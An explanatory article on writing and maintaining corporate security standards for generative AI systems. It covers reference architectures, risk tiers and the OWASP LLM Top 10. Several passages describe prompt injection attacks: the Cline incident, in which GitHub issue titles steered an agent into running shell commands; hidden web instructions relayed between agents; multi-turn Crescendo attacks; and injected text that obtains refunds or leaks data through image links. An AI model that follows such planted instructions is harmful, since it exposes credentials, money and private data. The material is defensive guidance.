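# Corporate security standards for developers of generative AI systems: writing them, having teams attest to them and keeping them current

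## What a corporate AI security standard is and why it goes out of date

A corporate AI security standard sets out specific, mandatory security requirements for a company's staff who build generative AI (GenAI) systems. A GenAI system is an application built around a model that produces text, code, images or actions. It may be a chatbot, a search tool that answers questions from company files, or an agent, which chooses and takes actions such as sending email or changing records. The development team, which builds and runs the system, must meet each requirement or obtain a recorded, time-limited exception.

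Some large companies have required their programmers to follow security standards for more than twenty years. Generative AI makes these standards harder to write because a model can follow text that nobody meant as an instruction. The standards are also harder to keep current because attacks, products and models change between revisions.

### Policy, standard, guideline and control

A policy states an aim that binds the whole company. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, gives the example of a policy under which all company-owned systems must require login credentials. A standard sets specific rules for meeting that aim, such as ISACA's example that staff may not share or transfer their user IDs. A guideline is advice, such as scanning all attachments and downloads for malware. A control is the measure that puts these requirements into effect. Information Shield's *Security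 Policies, Standards and Procedures* (2023) gives the example of a setting in Office 365 that forces a password change every 90 days.

For a development team, the most important distinction is between a standard and a guideline. *An Introduction to Information Security*, a 2017 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes standards as "normally compulsory within an organization", while guidelines allow for systems that differ too much for one rule. *Policies, Standards, Guidelines & Procedures* (2020), from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), likewise defines a standard as a set of minimum requirements for a new asset.

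The table applies the four terms to an invented example, a retailer's customer-support assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds.

| Term | Does it bind? | Invented refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes, the whole company | No outsider may use an AI system to obtain money or data they have no right to. |
| Standard | Yes, every development team | The payment service must refuse a refund above €100 unless an employee has approved it. |
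| Guideline | No | Show the employee the customer's original message beside the approval button. |
| Control | It is the measure itself | Code in the payment service that compares the amount with €100 and looks for the approval. |

Two teams could meet the same requirement with different controls. Everyday usage is looser than the table's, so a document's title matters less than whether a system can fail to meet its requirements. Information Shield complains that vendors call software settings "policy", and Deutsche Telekom titles its binding rules on AI "Privacy Requirement".

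Companies divide the work on these documents in different ways. At GitLab, which makes software for developers, a compliance team maintains the security policies and oversees the standards beneath them. Under GitLab's *Controlled Document Procedure*, any employee may propose a change, but only a document's designated owners can approve it. The people responsible for each control write the step-by-step procedures. A governance team reviews the documents every year. An exception needs approval from the department concerned and from the document's owner, who checks for other measures to reduce the risk.

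At Deutsche Telekom, security and privacy experts write requirements for the whole group, drawing on manufacturers' recommendations, industry standards and law. A Group Security Policy sits above these requirements and sets out responsibilities across the group's companies. Each system has an owner who is responsible for meeting the requirements, and who checks the system depends on its risk. According to the company's May 2022 booklet, *Privacy and Security Assessment*, experts advise on critical and complex projects and must approve them before launch. Owners of simpler systems sign a statement of compliance, a form of self-attestation, and the experts check a sample. About 3,700 projects and systems go through the process each year, which helps explain why the experts do not examine them all equally closely.

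### The parts of a GenAI system

The model turns input text into output text, and the rest of the system determines what goes in and what happens to the result. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. Retrieved documents are passages that the application looks up and adds to the input. Memory is text that the application saves from one session and adds to the input in later ones. Tools are functions that the model can request, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund.

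Suppose a customer of the invented retailer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The application combines the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools, any saved notes about the customer, the returns rules, the order record and the message into one text, which the model continues. If the continuation is a reply, the application displays it. If it is a request to use the refund tool, with an order number and an amount, ordinary code runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. That code, not the model, issues the refund, with whatever permissions the development team gave it, so a limit on refunds belongs in that code.

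Older software can reliably keep commands apart from data. For example, a programmer can send a database command and a customer's name through separate channels, and the database will never run the name as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because the application converts everything into one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the model computes each next token from the whole sequence. Markers show where the system prompt ends and the customer's message begins, and model makers train their models to give the system prompt precedence. But that precedence is a learned tendency that no code enforces, so a sentence in a retrieved document can steer the output much as the developer's instruction would.

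Microsoft gives the same explanation in its advice on threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a design could fail: traditional software treats untrusted input as data, while AI systems take conversation and instruction as a single stream. Its guidance for developers still recommends explicitly separating instructions from data, because this can make confusion between them rarer, even though it doesn't rule it out. Microsoft also assumes that the model will sometimes misread what people want, so its other recommendations include giving each tool the fewest permissions it needs and requiring human approval for irreversible actions.

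Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its developer's intention. A user can type it directly, or it can arrive indirectly in a document, web page or message that the model reads. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists files, issue comments and third-party data among the places where attackers hide it. A Microsoft post on observability (the ability to reconstruct what a system did) describes a hypothetical case. A research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the content to an email agent, which then forwards confidential documents to outsiders. Nothing crashes, and monitors that watch for errors and slow responses detect nothing unusual.

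### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to the project's page on GitHub, the code-hosting site, to sort issues, which are bug reports and requests that any GitHub user can post. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent used Anthropic's model Claude, responded to issues from anyone and could run shell commands, which are instructions to the computer it runs on. Each issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, so an attacker could write a title that instructed the agent to run a program. From there, the attacker could reach a separate nightly job that held the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

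The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. He followed up three times but received only a ticket number, he writes in *Clinejection* (2026), so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. But when the company replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours. The blog grith.ai counted roughly 4,000 downloads, a figure the news site LWN repeated in *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline found no malicious code in the package and no theft of user data.

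It is not quite certain how the intruder first got in. Khan thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious route but could not confirm it, and Cline describes the route without stating that the intruder took it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an outside investigation, concludes that the intruder used issue titles and dates the theft of the credentials to 27 January. The route did work when Khan tried it on his own copy of the project, where Claude ran his command every time.

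A standard could have closed this route, without anyone predicting the wording of the title, by forbidding any model that reads text from outsiders to have a tool that runs commands. A reviewer could check this by reading a single configuration file. Cline has since adopted a similar rule for future automation, which will be read-only and have no shell access. The unanswered report and the surviving token were older kinds of failure. Khan complained that Cline advertised its compliance with SOC 2, an auditing framework for service companies, while his messages to its security address went unanswered.

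### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

The best-documented corporate case is Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), the security practices and requirements its product teams follow. Microsoft made the SDL mandatory in 2004. It checks compliance with automated controls and human reviews, and recommends saving human reviews for the most critical systems. On 3 February 2026, Yonatan Zunger, the company's deputy chief information security officer, announced an extension of the SDL to AI in a post titled *Microsoft SDL*.

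In that post Microsoft gives several reasons why the older rules cannot be applied unchanged to GenAI. Traditional practice divides a system into zones and controls what passes between them. A GenAI application combines material from many zones in one prompt, and labels that mark a file as confidential or limit its use to one purpose become hard to enforce. Unsafe input can arrive through retrieved data, plugins, saved memory or a model update as well as through the user's message. Outputs vary from run to run, so a passed test gives weaker assurance than it would for ordinary code. Caches that hold temporary copies of data can leak them, and attackers can plant false content in the caches.

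Microsoft argues that training data and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) need the same protection as source code. In its example, poisoned training data makes a login system accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle as proof of identity. Some risks begin in business processes and interface design, which SDL reviewers used to leave to other specialists. New models and tools also arrive faster than the traditional review process can handle.

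Some of these reasons depart further from past practice than others. Guarding training data like source code applies an old rule to something new, whereas mixing instructions with data removes a separation that old rules depended on. By contrast, the key principle in GitLab's *Secure coding development guidelines* is to treat AI systems like other software and apply standard security practices, then add the risks specific to AI. The Cline incident gives some support to both companies' approaches, because the attacker got in by a route specific to AI, but tighter permissions and a properly revoked token would have prevented most of the damage.

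Microsoft organises the extension around six pillars:

- research into new threats;
- policy, which it revises as research and incidents come in;
- standards, which turn policy into practices and design patterns;
- enablement, its term for tools and training;
- collaboration across disciplines;
- continuous improvement.

The technical work falls into six areas:

- threat modelling for AI;
- observability;
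- protection of memory;
- agent identity and access rights;
- the release and management of models;
- shutdown mechanisms.

The post describes an approach but does not publish the requirements. Its entry on shutdown mechanisms, for instance, is one line about ensuring safe termination under adverse conditions. It does not specify how fast a Microsoft system must stop, who may stop it or how a team proves that the mechanism works. Microsoft promised more detail on each area, and the later post on observability comes closest to something a reviewer could test. It recommends that teams log prompts, responses, tool calls with their arguments, and the permissions in force, and that companies refuse to release a system whose runs they cannot reconstruct. In June, Microsoft (2026) added guidance on memory to its Zero Trust Workshop, a planning aid for customers. The guidance covers treating memory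 as a security boundary and knowing the origin and lifespan of what it holds.

Microsoft also warns against treating security policy as a checklist. It argues that because AI systems are flexible, their security requirements should leave room for teams to adapt them. That is sensible engineering advice, but it makes things harder for anyone who must sign or check a statement of compliance. The more freely a team may interpret a requirement, the less a reviewer learns from hearing that the team has met it.

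### What other companies publish

Deutsche Telekom has published a set of its internal AI requirements, the *Privacy Requirement* (2023). It contains 19 numbered statements, 16 of which use the word MUST and the others SHOULD or MAY. Each comes with a reason and the relevant articles of European data protection law. Four are specific to generative AI. For example, teams must tell users if the system stores their prompts, and should remove personal data from prompts unless the purpose requires it. An AI system cannot go live until it meets the requirements or its team has agreed alternative measures. The document has the form of a standard, but it covers privacy, and none of its statements deals with prompt injection or limits what an agent's tools may do.

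GitLab publishes most of its controlled documents, the ones whose changes need formal approval, and keeps those with confidential content internal. Its AI material is mainly guidance. In June 2025 it set up a group to work on firmer requirements. The group's charter, *AI Security Working Group* (2025), lists as one goal an automatic check to block code changes that don't meet the company's secure development standards for AI, but it does not contain those standards.

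Microsoft explains its method but not its rules, Deutsche Telekom publishes rules for a related subject, and GitLab offers advice and a plan. None of these documents is a complete security standard for GenAI systems that an outsider could apply. Three companies are too few to tell how common secrecy is, and others may have published more. Companies have an understandable reason to publish less, since a detailed list of requirements and exceptions would help an attacker look for gaps.

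### Three causes of obsolescence

Security documents have always gone out of date. In 2017 NIST was already recommending that organisations regularly review their policies on particular technologies, because the technologies change so often. GitLab requires at least one review a year, with extra updates as needed. In the Cline case, the unauthorised release came 58 days after the issue-sorting agent was introduced, so the whole episode could have fallen between two annual reviews.

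New attack techniques can defeat a system that has not changed. In a Crescendo attack, which Microsoft cites in its post on observability, the attacker leads a model towards forbidden output over many turns, each harmless on its own. A system could meet a requirement to screen every message separately and still be vulnerable to Crescendo. Documents that copy public lists of weaknesses also go out of date when those lists are updated. In August 2026 GitLab's coding guidelines still reproduced version 1.1 of OWASP's top-ten list for language-model applications, although OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses, had already replaced that version.

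New system capabilities create gaps even when attackers learn nothing new. For example, *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, a newsletter, points out that an attacker has to succeed in a single prompt if the system has no memory. Once memory is added, the attacker can influence the system gradually, or plant a false note that affects its behaviour long after the conversation has ended. GitLab formed its working group because it was moving from separate AI features to a platform for agents. The invented support assistant might likewise have begun as a chatbot that only answered questions. A standard written then could cover offensive replies but not refunds, so the assistant would still pass it after gaining the power to pay out money.

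A change of model or supplier is harder for a development team to notice, because its own application stays the same. If the invented retailer's model provider replaces the model behind an existing name, the assistant may respond differently to injected text even though nobody at the retailer has changed any code. Last quarter's test results then describe a model the retailer no longer uses. There is less public evidence for this cause than for the others. Microsoft reports that model updates outpace traditional reviews, and suggests monitoring usage measurements for changes in behaviour after an update. It gives no example of an update breaking a control.

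The Cline affair is a partial example, involving an infrastructure supplier. Attackers could reach Cline's credentials partly through GitHub's cache, which stores files shared by different automated jobs in a project. They could plant files there once the legitimate ones were gone. Khan explains that until November 2025 GitHub cleared out an overfull cache only once every 24 hours. On 20 November it began to do so immediately, which allowed an attacker to flood the cache and replace its contents within minutes. A project with an exposed release job became easier to attack that day, even if its developers had changed nothing.

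## Deciding what the standard covers and drawing the reference architecture

A company that wants a standard must first decide which systems it covers, then draw an approved design that development teams can copy. A fuller version of the invented retailer's support assistant illustrates both steps. The assistant reads customers' tickets and a knowledge base of returns rules and help articles, looks up orders, and issues refunds without asking an employee. The refund limit is now $200, replacing the old limit of €100. An outside company hosts the model, and the retailer's developers wrote the code around it.

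### Four choices about scope

Whether a company builds a system or buys it decides how much its own staff can secure. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, sets out five levels of ownership:

1. an employee uses a public chatbot;
2. the company buys a business application with AI features;
3. it builds an application on somebody else's model;
4. it fine-tunes such a model, which means training it further on the company's own data;
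5. it trains a model from scratch.

When a company buys an application, it can negotiate the contract, forbid the vendor to train on its data and control who logs in, but it can't add checks to the vendor's code. A standard written for development teams will miss these products unless it also makes the employee who buys one responsible for it.

What the standard covers also depends on who hosts the model. A provider that hosts the model receives the prompts and can change the model. A company that runs its own model has to protect the weights, the servers and any training data. AWS advises classifying a fine-tuned model at the highest sensitivity of the data that went into it, because the model cannot control who sees what it has learned. To fully remove one customer's data, the company has to train a new version without it. *Zero Trust for AI Systems*, by the independent researcher Campbell,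 argues that existing security frameworks give limited guidance on model supply chains and training data, so a company that runs its own models may have to write more of those requirements itself.

Agents differ from chatbots in both agency and autonomy. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* defines agency as what a system is able and permitted to do, and autonomy as how far it acts without a person's approval. Permissions limit agency, while approval and monitoring limit autonomy. An agent might be able to change many systems but need approval for each change.

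Finally, the standard should cover internal assistants as well as the systems that customers can reach. Strangers can attack customer-facing systems directly, but internal assistants often have access to far more. Microsoft warns that AI search can quickly turn up badly protected files that used to be hard to find, and that ungoverned agents often hold extensive permissions across a company's systems.

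### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, North Korean hackers stole cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update* put the total at about $6.3 billion. The hackers used an AI tool inside the company as part of their route.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the report Binance published on 3 November. In June, an engineer who worked on the company's wallets clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. In September, somebody posing as a project director approached a second engineer about a job. During an interview, this engineer downloaded an "assignment" to his work computer. It contained malware that his security software missed.

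On 20 October the attackers used the internal AI tool, through that computer, to break into the first engineer's machine and a third engineer's. The first engineer's machine held a token for deploying containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers deployed their own container, and the transfers that Muncaster lists took about four minutes.

Muncaster's account does not explain how the AI tool opened the other computers. The attackers may have injected prompts or used permissions that the tool already had. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every other step was conventional and needed no model. Segal sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but the published sequence supports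 him here. An ordinary rule about deployment tokens might have helped as much as any rule about AI.

Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, has since said the theft might be linked to excessive access that the company granted while introducing internal AI tools, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), which adds that the technical cause remains unsettled. Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that the company is also tightening staff permissions that it loosened during the year's AI push.

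A standard that covered only customer-facing systems would have exempted this tool. Covering it might not have stopped the theft, but reviewers could at least have asked which other computers the tool could reach and why. It is therefore better to set the scope by what a system can read and change than by who uses it.

### Finding systems that nobody declared

The security team can apply a standard only to systems it knows about. SecPro, a security newsletter, recommends an inventory that records which models a company uses, where they run, which datasets support them, which applications call them, and which people or services have access. Google's security staff have similarly widened their coverage. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, lists what they cover: applications, agents, assistants, training datasets, models and the infrastructure beneath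 them.

Asking teams to declare their systems won't find them all. As SecPro points out, developers experiment with outside models, teams subscribe to products with AI features, and business units set up assistants without involving the security team. This is commonly called shadow AI. *Part 1* (kmithilesh, 2026), by an employee of the security vendor Netskope, describes how the usual monitors miss it. An agent may log in through a personal account that the company's identity system doesn't cover. Calls to a model look like ordinary encrypted web traffic. Data-loss rules search for copied files, not for confidential text in a chat. Netskope sells monitoring, but all three gaps are plausible.

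A security team can close some of these gaps by comparing records that other departments already keep. It can search source code for model providers' libraries and access keys, check bills and expense claims for payments to those providers, and export a list of agents from every platform where staff can build them. If the invented retailer's cloud bill shows more model usage than its declared systems could produce, somebody traces the charge to a project and then to an owner.

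Platform lists also have gaps. *NIST AI RMF & ISO 42001 Alignment* (2026), an independent site about Microsoft's security products, distinguishes agents in Microsoft's current identity system from older "classic" agents. A company has to inventory the classic agents separately, and some may never have gone through secure development. The site also lists a query for agents that have no owner or require no login. These agents deserve early attention because nobody can attest to the security of a system that has no owner.

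IBM's 2025 research on data breaches found that organisations with a lot of ungoverned shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average, according to *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026). This correlation doesn't show that shadow AI caused the extra cost, since a company that loses track of its AI systems may be careless in other ways.

### How Google, AWS and Microsoft sort systems

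Google, AWS and Microsoft have all published schemes that a company can borrow from. Google (2025) describes the risk map at the centre of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which began in 2023 as a public version of the company's internal framework. The map divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, shows where each of 15 risks occurs and links the risks to controls. *Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF)*, a set of third-party notes, gives the example of validating a model's output before an application processes it. Both the makers of models and the companies that use them are responsible for this control, which addresses prompt injection, rogue actions and leaks of sensitive data.

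Google's current SAIF site still lists the 15 risks and now has a separate part on agents. An unofficial summary, *Google SAIF*, reports that Google has donated the map to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, so later versions may come from the coalition. The map helps a development team look for gaps in one system but doesn't rank systems against each other, so a company still has to decide which to review first.

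AWS sorts whole systems, but by one criterion at a time. Its ownership matrix uses a customer-support chatbot built on another company's model as its example of Scope 3. In that scope, the retailer has to do its own threat modelling and restrict data before the model receives it. But a chatbot that quotes the returns policy and an agent that pays refunds would both be in Scope 3, because the matrix sorts by who owns the model and data.

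AWS added the agent matrix in late 2025, after finding that older AI security frameworks did not always extend to agents. It illustrates the four scopes with a calendar assistant:

1. No agency: the assistant finds free times, and a person books the meeting.
2. Prescribed agency: it proposes a time and sends the invitation once a person approves.
3. Supervised agency: a person asks for a meeting, and it books one without further approval.
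4. Full agency: it notices in a meeting summary that people agreed to meet, and books a time unprompted.

The scheme's current page, AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, keeps these scopes. For each one, AWS lists controls under six headings, including identity, memory and logging. A reviewer could test some of these controls, such as approvals that expire after a set time, but would find it much harder to decide what counts as passing "self-healing security", which AWS lists for Scope 4.

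AWS defines agency and autonomy separately, but its scopes raise both together, so an agent with wide powers and strict approval doesn't clearly fit any scope. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes a version with more dimensions. AWS's matrix also leaves out the stakes, so booking a meeting and wiring a million dollars could both fall in Scope 3. The invented assistant is in Scope 3 if a ticket counts as a human request, and in Scope 4 if it counts as an outside event that triggers the agent. Either way, the person who triggers the refund is a stranger who stands to receive the money, unlike the employee in AWS's example, who wants a meeting.

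Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* announced a Zero Trust reference architecture for AI in March 2026. Zero Trust means checking every request, even when it comes from inside the company's network. The architecture has three principles: verify the identity and behaviour of agents and users, give each the least access it needs, and design on the assumption that an attacker will get in. Microsoft places new trust boundaries between users and agents, between models and data, and between people and automated decisions. The architecture shows how controls work together but, like Google's map, has no tiers for ranking systems. Microsoft's related workshop covers 700 controls, including some for devices, networks and other subjects besides AI.

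In June Microsoft added AI checks to its automated assessment tool, which examines the settings and activity in a customer's Microsoft environment, so a system that runs elsewhere may need a separate check. Microsoft also encourages its sales partners to use the tool to start work with customers. AWS recommends its own Bedrock products throughout its guidance. When customers asked Google for more detail on SAIF, it responded with *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Chuvakin, 2025), which covers applying the controls in Google's own cloud. Advice tied to a supplier's products can still be good, but a company that writes each control without a product name can compare suppliers or build the control itself.

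### Drawing the support assistant

A reference architecture shows a system's components, data flows and trust boundaries, with the controls on them. The author starts by listing the components. The fictional assistant has a ticket form, application code, a hosted model, a knowledge base, an order system, a payment service, a reply channel and logs. The people who can edit the knowledge base belong on the drawing too.

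The next step is to draw the data flows and label each arrow with what it carries. The labels need to be detailed because an order record, for example, contains text that a customer typed in the delivery note and gift message, even though the record looks like the retailer's own data.

The author then marks the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts that the company trusts to different degrees. *Reference data flows and threat models for security evaluations*, technical guidance for people who build agents, treats every step in the data flow as a potential boundary. The model's output crosses a boundary when it returns to the application, because an attacker's text may have influenced it.

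Each arrow also needs an identity, which determines whose permissions the request uses. Suppose the assistant's account can read every order, while a customer may read only their own. If the order system checks only the assistant's account, a customer can ask for a stranger's address and get it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. In guidance that Pogorelec summarises, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend applying the user's own permissions when the system retrieves data, so that records the user may not read never reach the model.

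The last step is to put a control at each boundary. In AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a 2026 summary of its advice to NIST, the most important rule is to enforce limits with fixed code outside the model, as the retailer does with its refund limit. AWS calls this code the "security box", and every exchange between the agent and the outside world passes through it.

The table applies these steps to the invented assistant.

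| Boundary | Untrusted input | Worst outcome | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to application | The ticket, its attachments and any claim about who wrote it | An attacker poses as another customer | Take the customer's identity from the login, never from the ticket |
| Knowledge base to model | Articles, including text from manufacturers | One planted sentence affects every conversation | Let only named editors publish, and have a second person check changes |
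| Order system to model | Delivery notes and gift messages | Hidden instructions arrive inside a genuine order, or the model receives strangers' addresses | Return only the logged-in customer's orders, without the free text |
| Model to application | The model's output | The application runs a tool that nobody intended | Accept only listed tools, and check every order number and amount |
| Application to payment service | The refund request | Thousands of false refunds, each within the limit | Check the order, price, earlier refunds, $200 limit and daily total; pay only to the original card |
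| Application to customer | The reply | The assistant sends private data or a malicious link | Send only to the account holder, and remove links to other sites |

The daily total matters because the $200 limit applies to each refund separately. An attacker who finds wording that works could repeat it across many accounts, and 1,000 refunds of $200 come to $200,000. If the payment service caps automatic refunds at $5,000 a day, the retailer can lose no more than that, whatever the model does.

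AWS writes that manipulating the model cannot bypass controls outside it. This is true of the limits those controls set, but the model still decides what happens within them. A customer can inject text to obtain $199 for a working kettle, and none of the checks in the table would detect it.

Rittenhouse and Johnson also warn against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. The invented assistant has all three. The retailer could split it into two models. The first would read the ticket and fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list, but would have no access to orders or tools. The second would receive the form and the order, but never the ticket, and could request a refund and write the reply. Customers whose complaints don't fit the list would have to wait for an employee.

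### Assigning a risk tier

A risk tier sets how much scrutiny a system gets. The company has to add the stakes that AWS's matrices leave out, and the invented retailer does so with three tiers:

- Low: the system reads only public material and cannot change anything.
- Medium: it reads confidential or personal data, or makes changes that an employee approves one by one.
- High: it acts without approval on money, personal records or other computer systems, or it combines the three capabilities that Rittenhouse and Johnson warn about.

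A system goes into the highest tier that fits. The support assistant is high on both counts, and an internal tool that could open colleagues' computers, as Binance's apparently could, would also be high. The retailer assigns the tier before considering any controls, because controls can fail and a later release may remove them. It can also use the tier to help choose an assurance level in a published standard such as OWASP's AISVS.

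Requiring approval for every refund would remove one of the two reasons for the high tier. AWS recommends that a person make the final decision on high-consequence operations, such as starting financial transactions. But it warns that too many approval requests lead reviewers to approve by reflex. To avoid this, it recommends recording what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards, then relaxing approval for one type of operation at a time. The retailer would therefore have started with an employee approving every refund. It would have dropped approval for smaller refunds only once the records supported doing so, and would restore it if errors rose.

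### Reuse and its costs

With an approved architecture, the next team to build a support tool does not have to work out where the refund limit belongs, and reviewers can concentrate on what differs from the approved design. AWS argues that managing tool access separately for each agent becomes unmanageable as the numbers grow, and recommends a central gateway between agents and tools. Connecting 20 agents directly to 15 tools can create 300 connections to secure, compared with 35 through a gateway. The company must still decide which agent may use which tool, but it enforces those decisions in one place. A flaw in the gateway would also affect every agent behind it. AWS sells such a gateway and cites its own operating experience, but gives no figures for incidents avoided or work saved.

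The benefits disappear when teams depart from the design without telling anyone. A team with a deadline may connect its agent directly to the payment service because the gateway lacks a function it needs. The drawing shows a check that the real system skips, and a reviewer who trusts the drawing will approve the system. Recording exceptions and comparing the drawing with the live configuration both help.

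A team can also follow the design faithfully when the design is out of date. AWS explains that controls for earlier generative AI applications could rely on a compromised exchange affecting only one request and its response. That no longer holds for applications with memory and tools. In other cases, the agents are older than the controls. According to *NIST AI RMF & ISO 42001 Alignment*, some of Microsoft's access controls work only with its newer agents, so a company may have to rebuild its classic agents before they can comply.

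## Using vulnerability lists and attack catalogues

The diagram of the hypothetical support assistant shows where untrusted text enters and where money leaves, but whoever drew it can add controls only against attacks they have thought of. Public vulnerability lists and attack catalogues help them find what they missed. A vulnerability list names common weaknesses, such as an agent having more permissions than it needs. An attack catalogue describes what attackers do, such as hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read.

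Neither a vulnerability list nor an attack catalogue is a set of requirements. "Excessive agency" is an entry on OWASP's best-known AI list, but a reviewer can't fail a system for it until somebody has written down how much agency is too much. The retailer did that by setting its limit of $200 per refund and its cap of $5,000 a day. It based those figures on what it could afford to lose, so no public list could have supplied them. OWASP publishes testable requirements in a separate document, AISVS.

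### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list for applications built on large language models (LLMs) in early August 2026. The document has grown from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). It keeps all ten categories from the 2025 edition, renames one and changes the rank of eight.

| 2026 rank | Weakness | 2025 rank | What it covers |
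|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text, images or sound that make a model act against its developer's intention |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Personal, confidential or proprietary data reaching people with no right to it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Models, datasets and software from outside that someone has tampered with |
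| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Corrupted training data, including data for fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Cheap requests that trigger expensive work |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that a person or program acts on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of instructions, tool descriptions and other text that users should not see |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the numerical index that lets a system search documents by meaning |
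| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Programs that run or display a model's output without checking it |

Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that excessive agency rose because companies now deploy agents where they used to deploy chatbots. Citadelo illustrates the weakness with a tool that summarises email. The tool only needs to read messages, using the permissions of the person who asked for the summary. If it can also send messages, an attacker who injects a prompt can send them too. If it also runs under its own account with broad permissions, the attacker can send mail as anyone.

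Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the promotion. He argued to ReversingLabs that an AI system needs substantial agency to find and repair its own security flaws, so restricting it could leave it less secure. That may be a fair point about an agent whose job is to fix software, but it has little bearing on the support assistant, which has no reason to repair software.

Unbounded consumption rose four places, more than any other entry. One request to an agent can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations, so a limit on requests no longer limits the bill. The 2026 entry recommends limits on tokens and spending, and circuit breakers that halt an agent stuck in a loop.

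Improper output handling fell furthest, although OWASP widened the entry to include programs that automatically load outside content mentioned in a model's reply. For example, an attacker could get the support assistant to include an image whose web address contains the customer's home address. When the customer's mail program fetches the image, it sends the home address to the attacker's server. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP security tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because everything above it had become more urgent.

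OWASP used to call hidden context exposure "system prompt leakage". The new name also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policies and anything else that the application adds to the input without showing the user. SC Media reports, in an article produced with OWASP, that developers should assume users can discover all of this material and should keep passwords and access tokens out of it. The retailer could mention the $200 limit in its system prompt without much worry, because the payment service enforces the limit even if a customer learns the figure.

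### Votes and incidents

Hundreds of practitioners voted on the ranking, as in earlier editions. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Steve Wilson, the project's co-founder, told ReversingLabs that classifiers processed these records and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders wanted a wide gap between the vote and the data to be able to change an entry's rank, but they did not want a single noisy year of data to override the practitioners.

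Voters and the incident data differed most on misinformation. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh. Invicti, a security vendor, suspects that voters were still picturing a chatbot whose user believes a false answer. An agent may act on the false answer itself, so if the support assistant misreads the returns rules, the retailer bears the loss.

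Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on incident counts alone it would have missed the top ten. The weighting, 75% for the vote and 25% for incidents, does not fully explain how it stayed first. Invicti reports that the vote and the incident data fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If that means second place in both, its weighted average rank is 2. Prompt injection ranked eleventh at best on incidents, so its weighted average rank is at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which would have placed it below sensitive information disclosure.

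OWASP therefore probably combined scores, which would let a large lead in the vote make up for a low incident score. With invented scores and the vote weighted at 75%, an entry that scores 100 in the vote and 20 in the incidents gets 80 overall, which beats an entry that scores 75 in both. Under this method, prompt injection's first place would depend on the size of its lead in the vote, which can't be determined from the published rank.

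### Why recorded prompt injections are rare

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). If OWASP is right, the count understates the danger, because it would rise if companies relaxed their defenses.

The explanation is plausible, but OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Wilson, also at OWASP, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

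Both could be true if the successful defences lie outside the model. An injection could succeed against a model that has no permission to do damage, and nobody would file a report. But if companies generally restricted their agents that well, incidents of excessive agency should also be rare, and they rank high in the record. This is only weak evidence against OWASP, since some of those incidents may have happened without an attacker.

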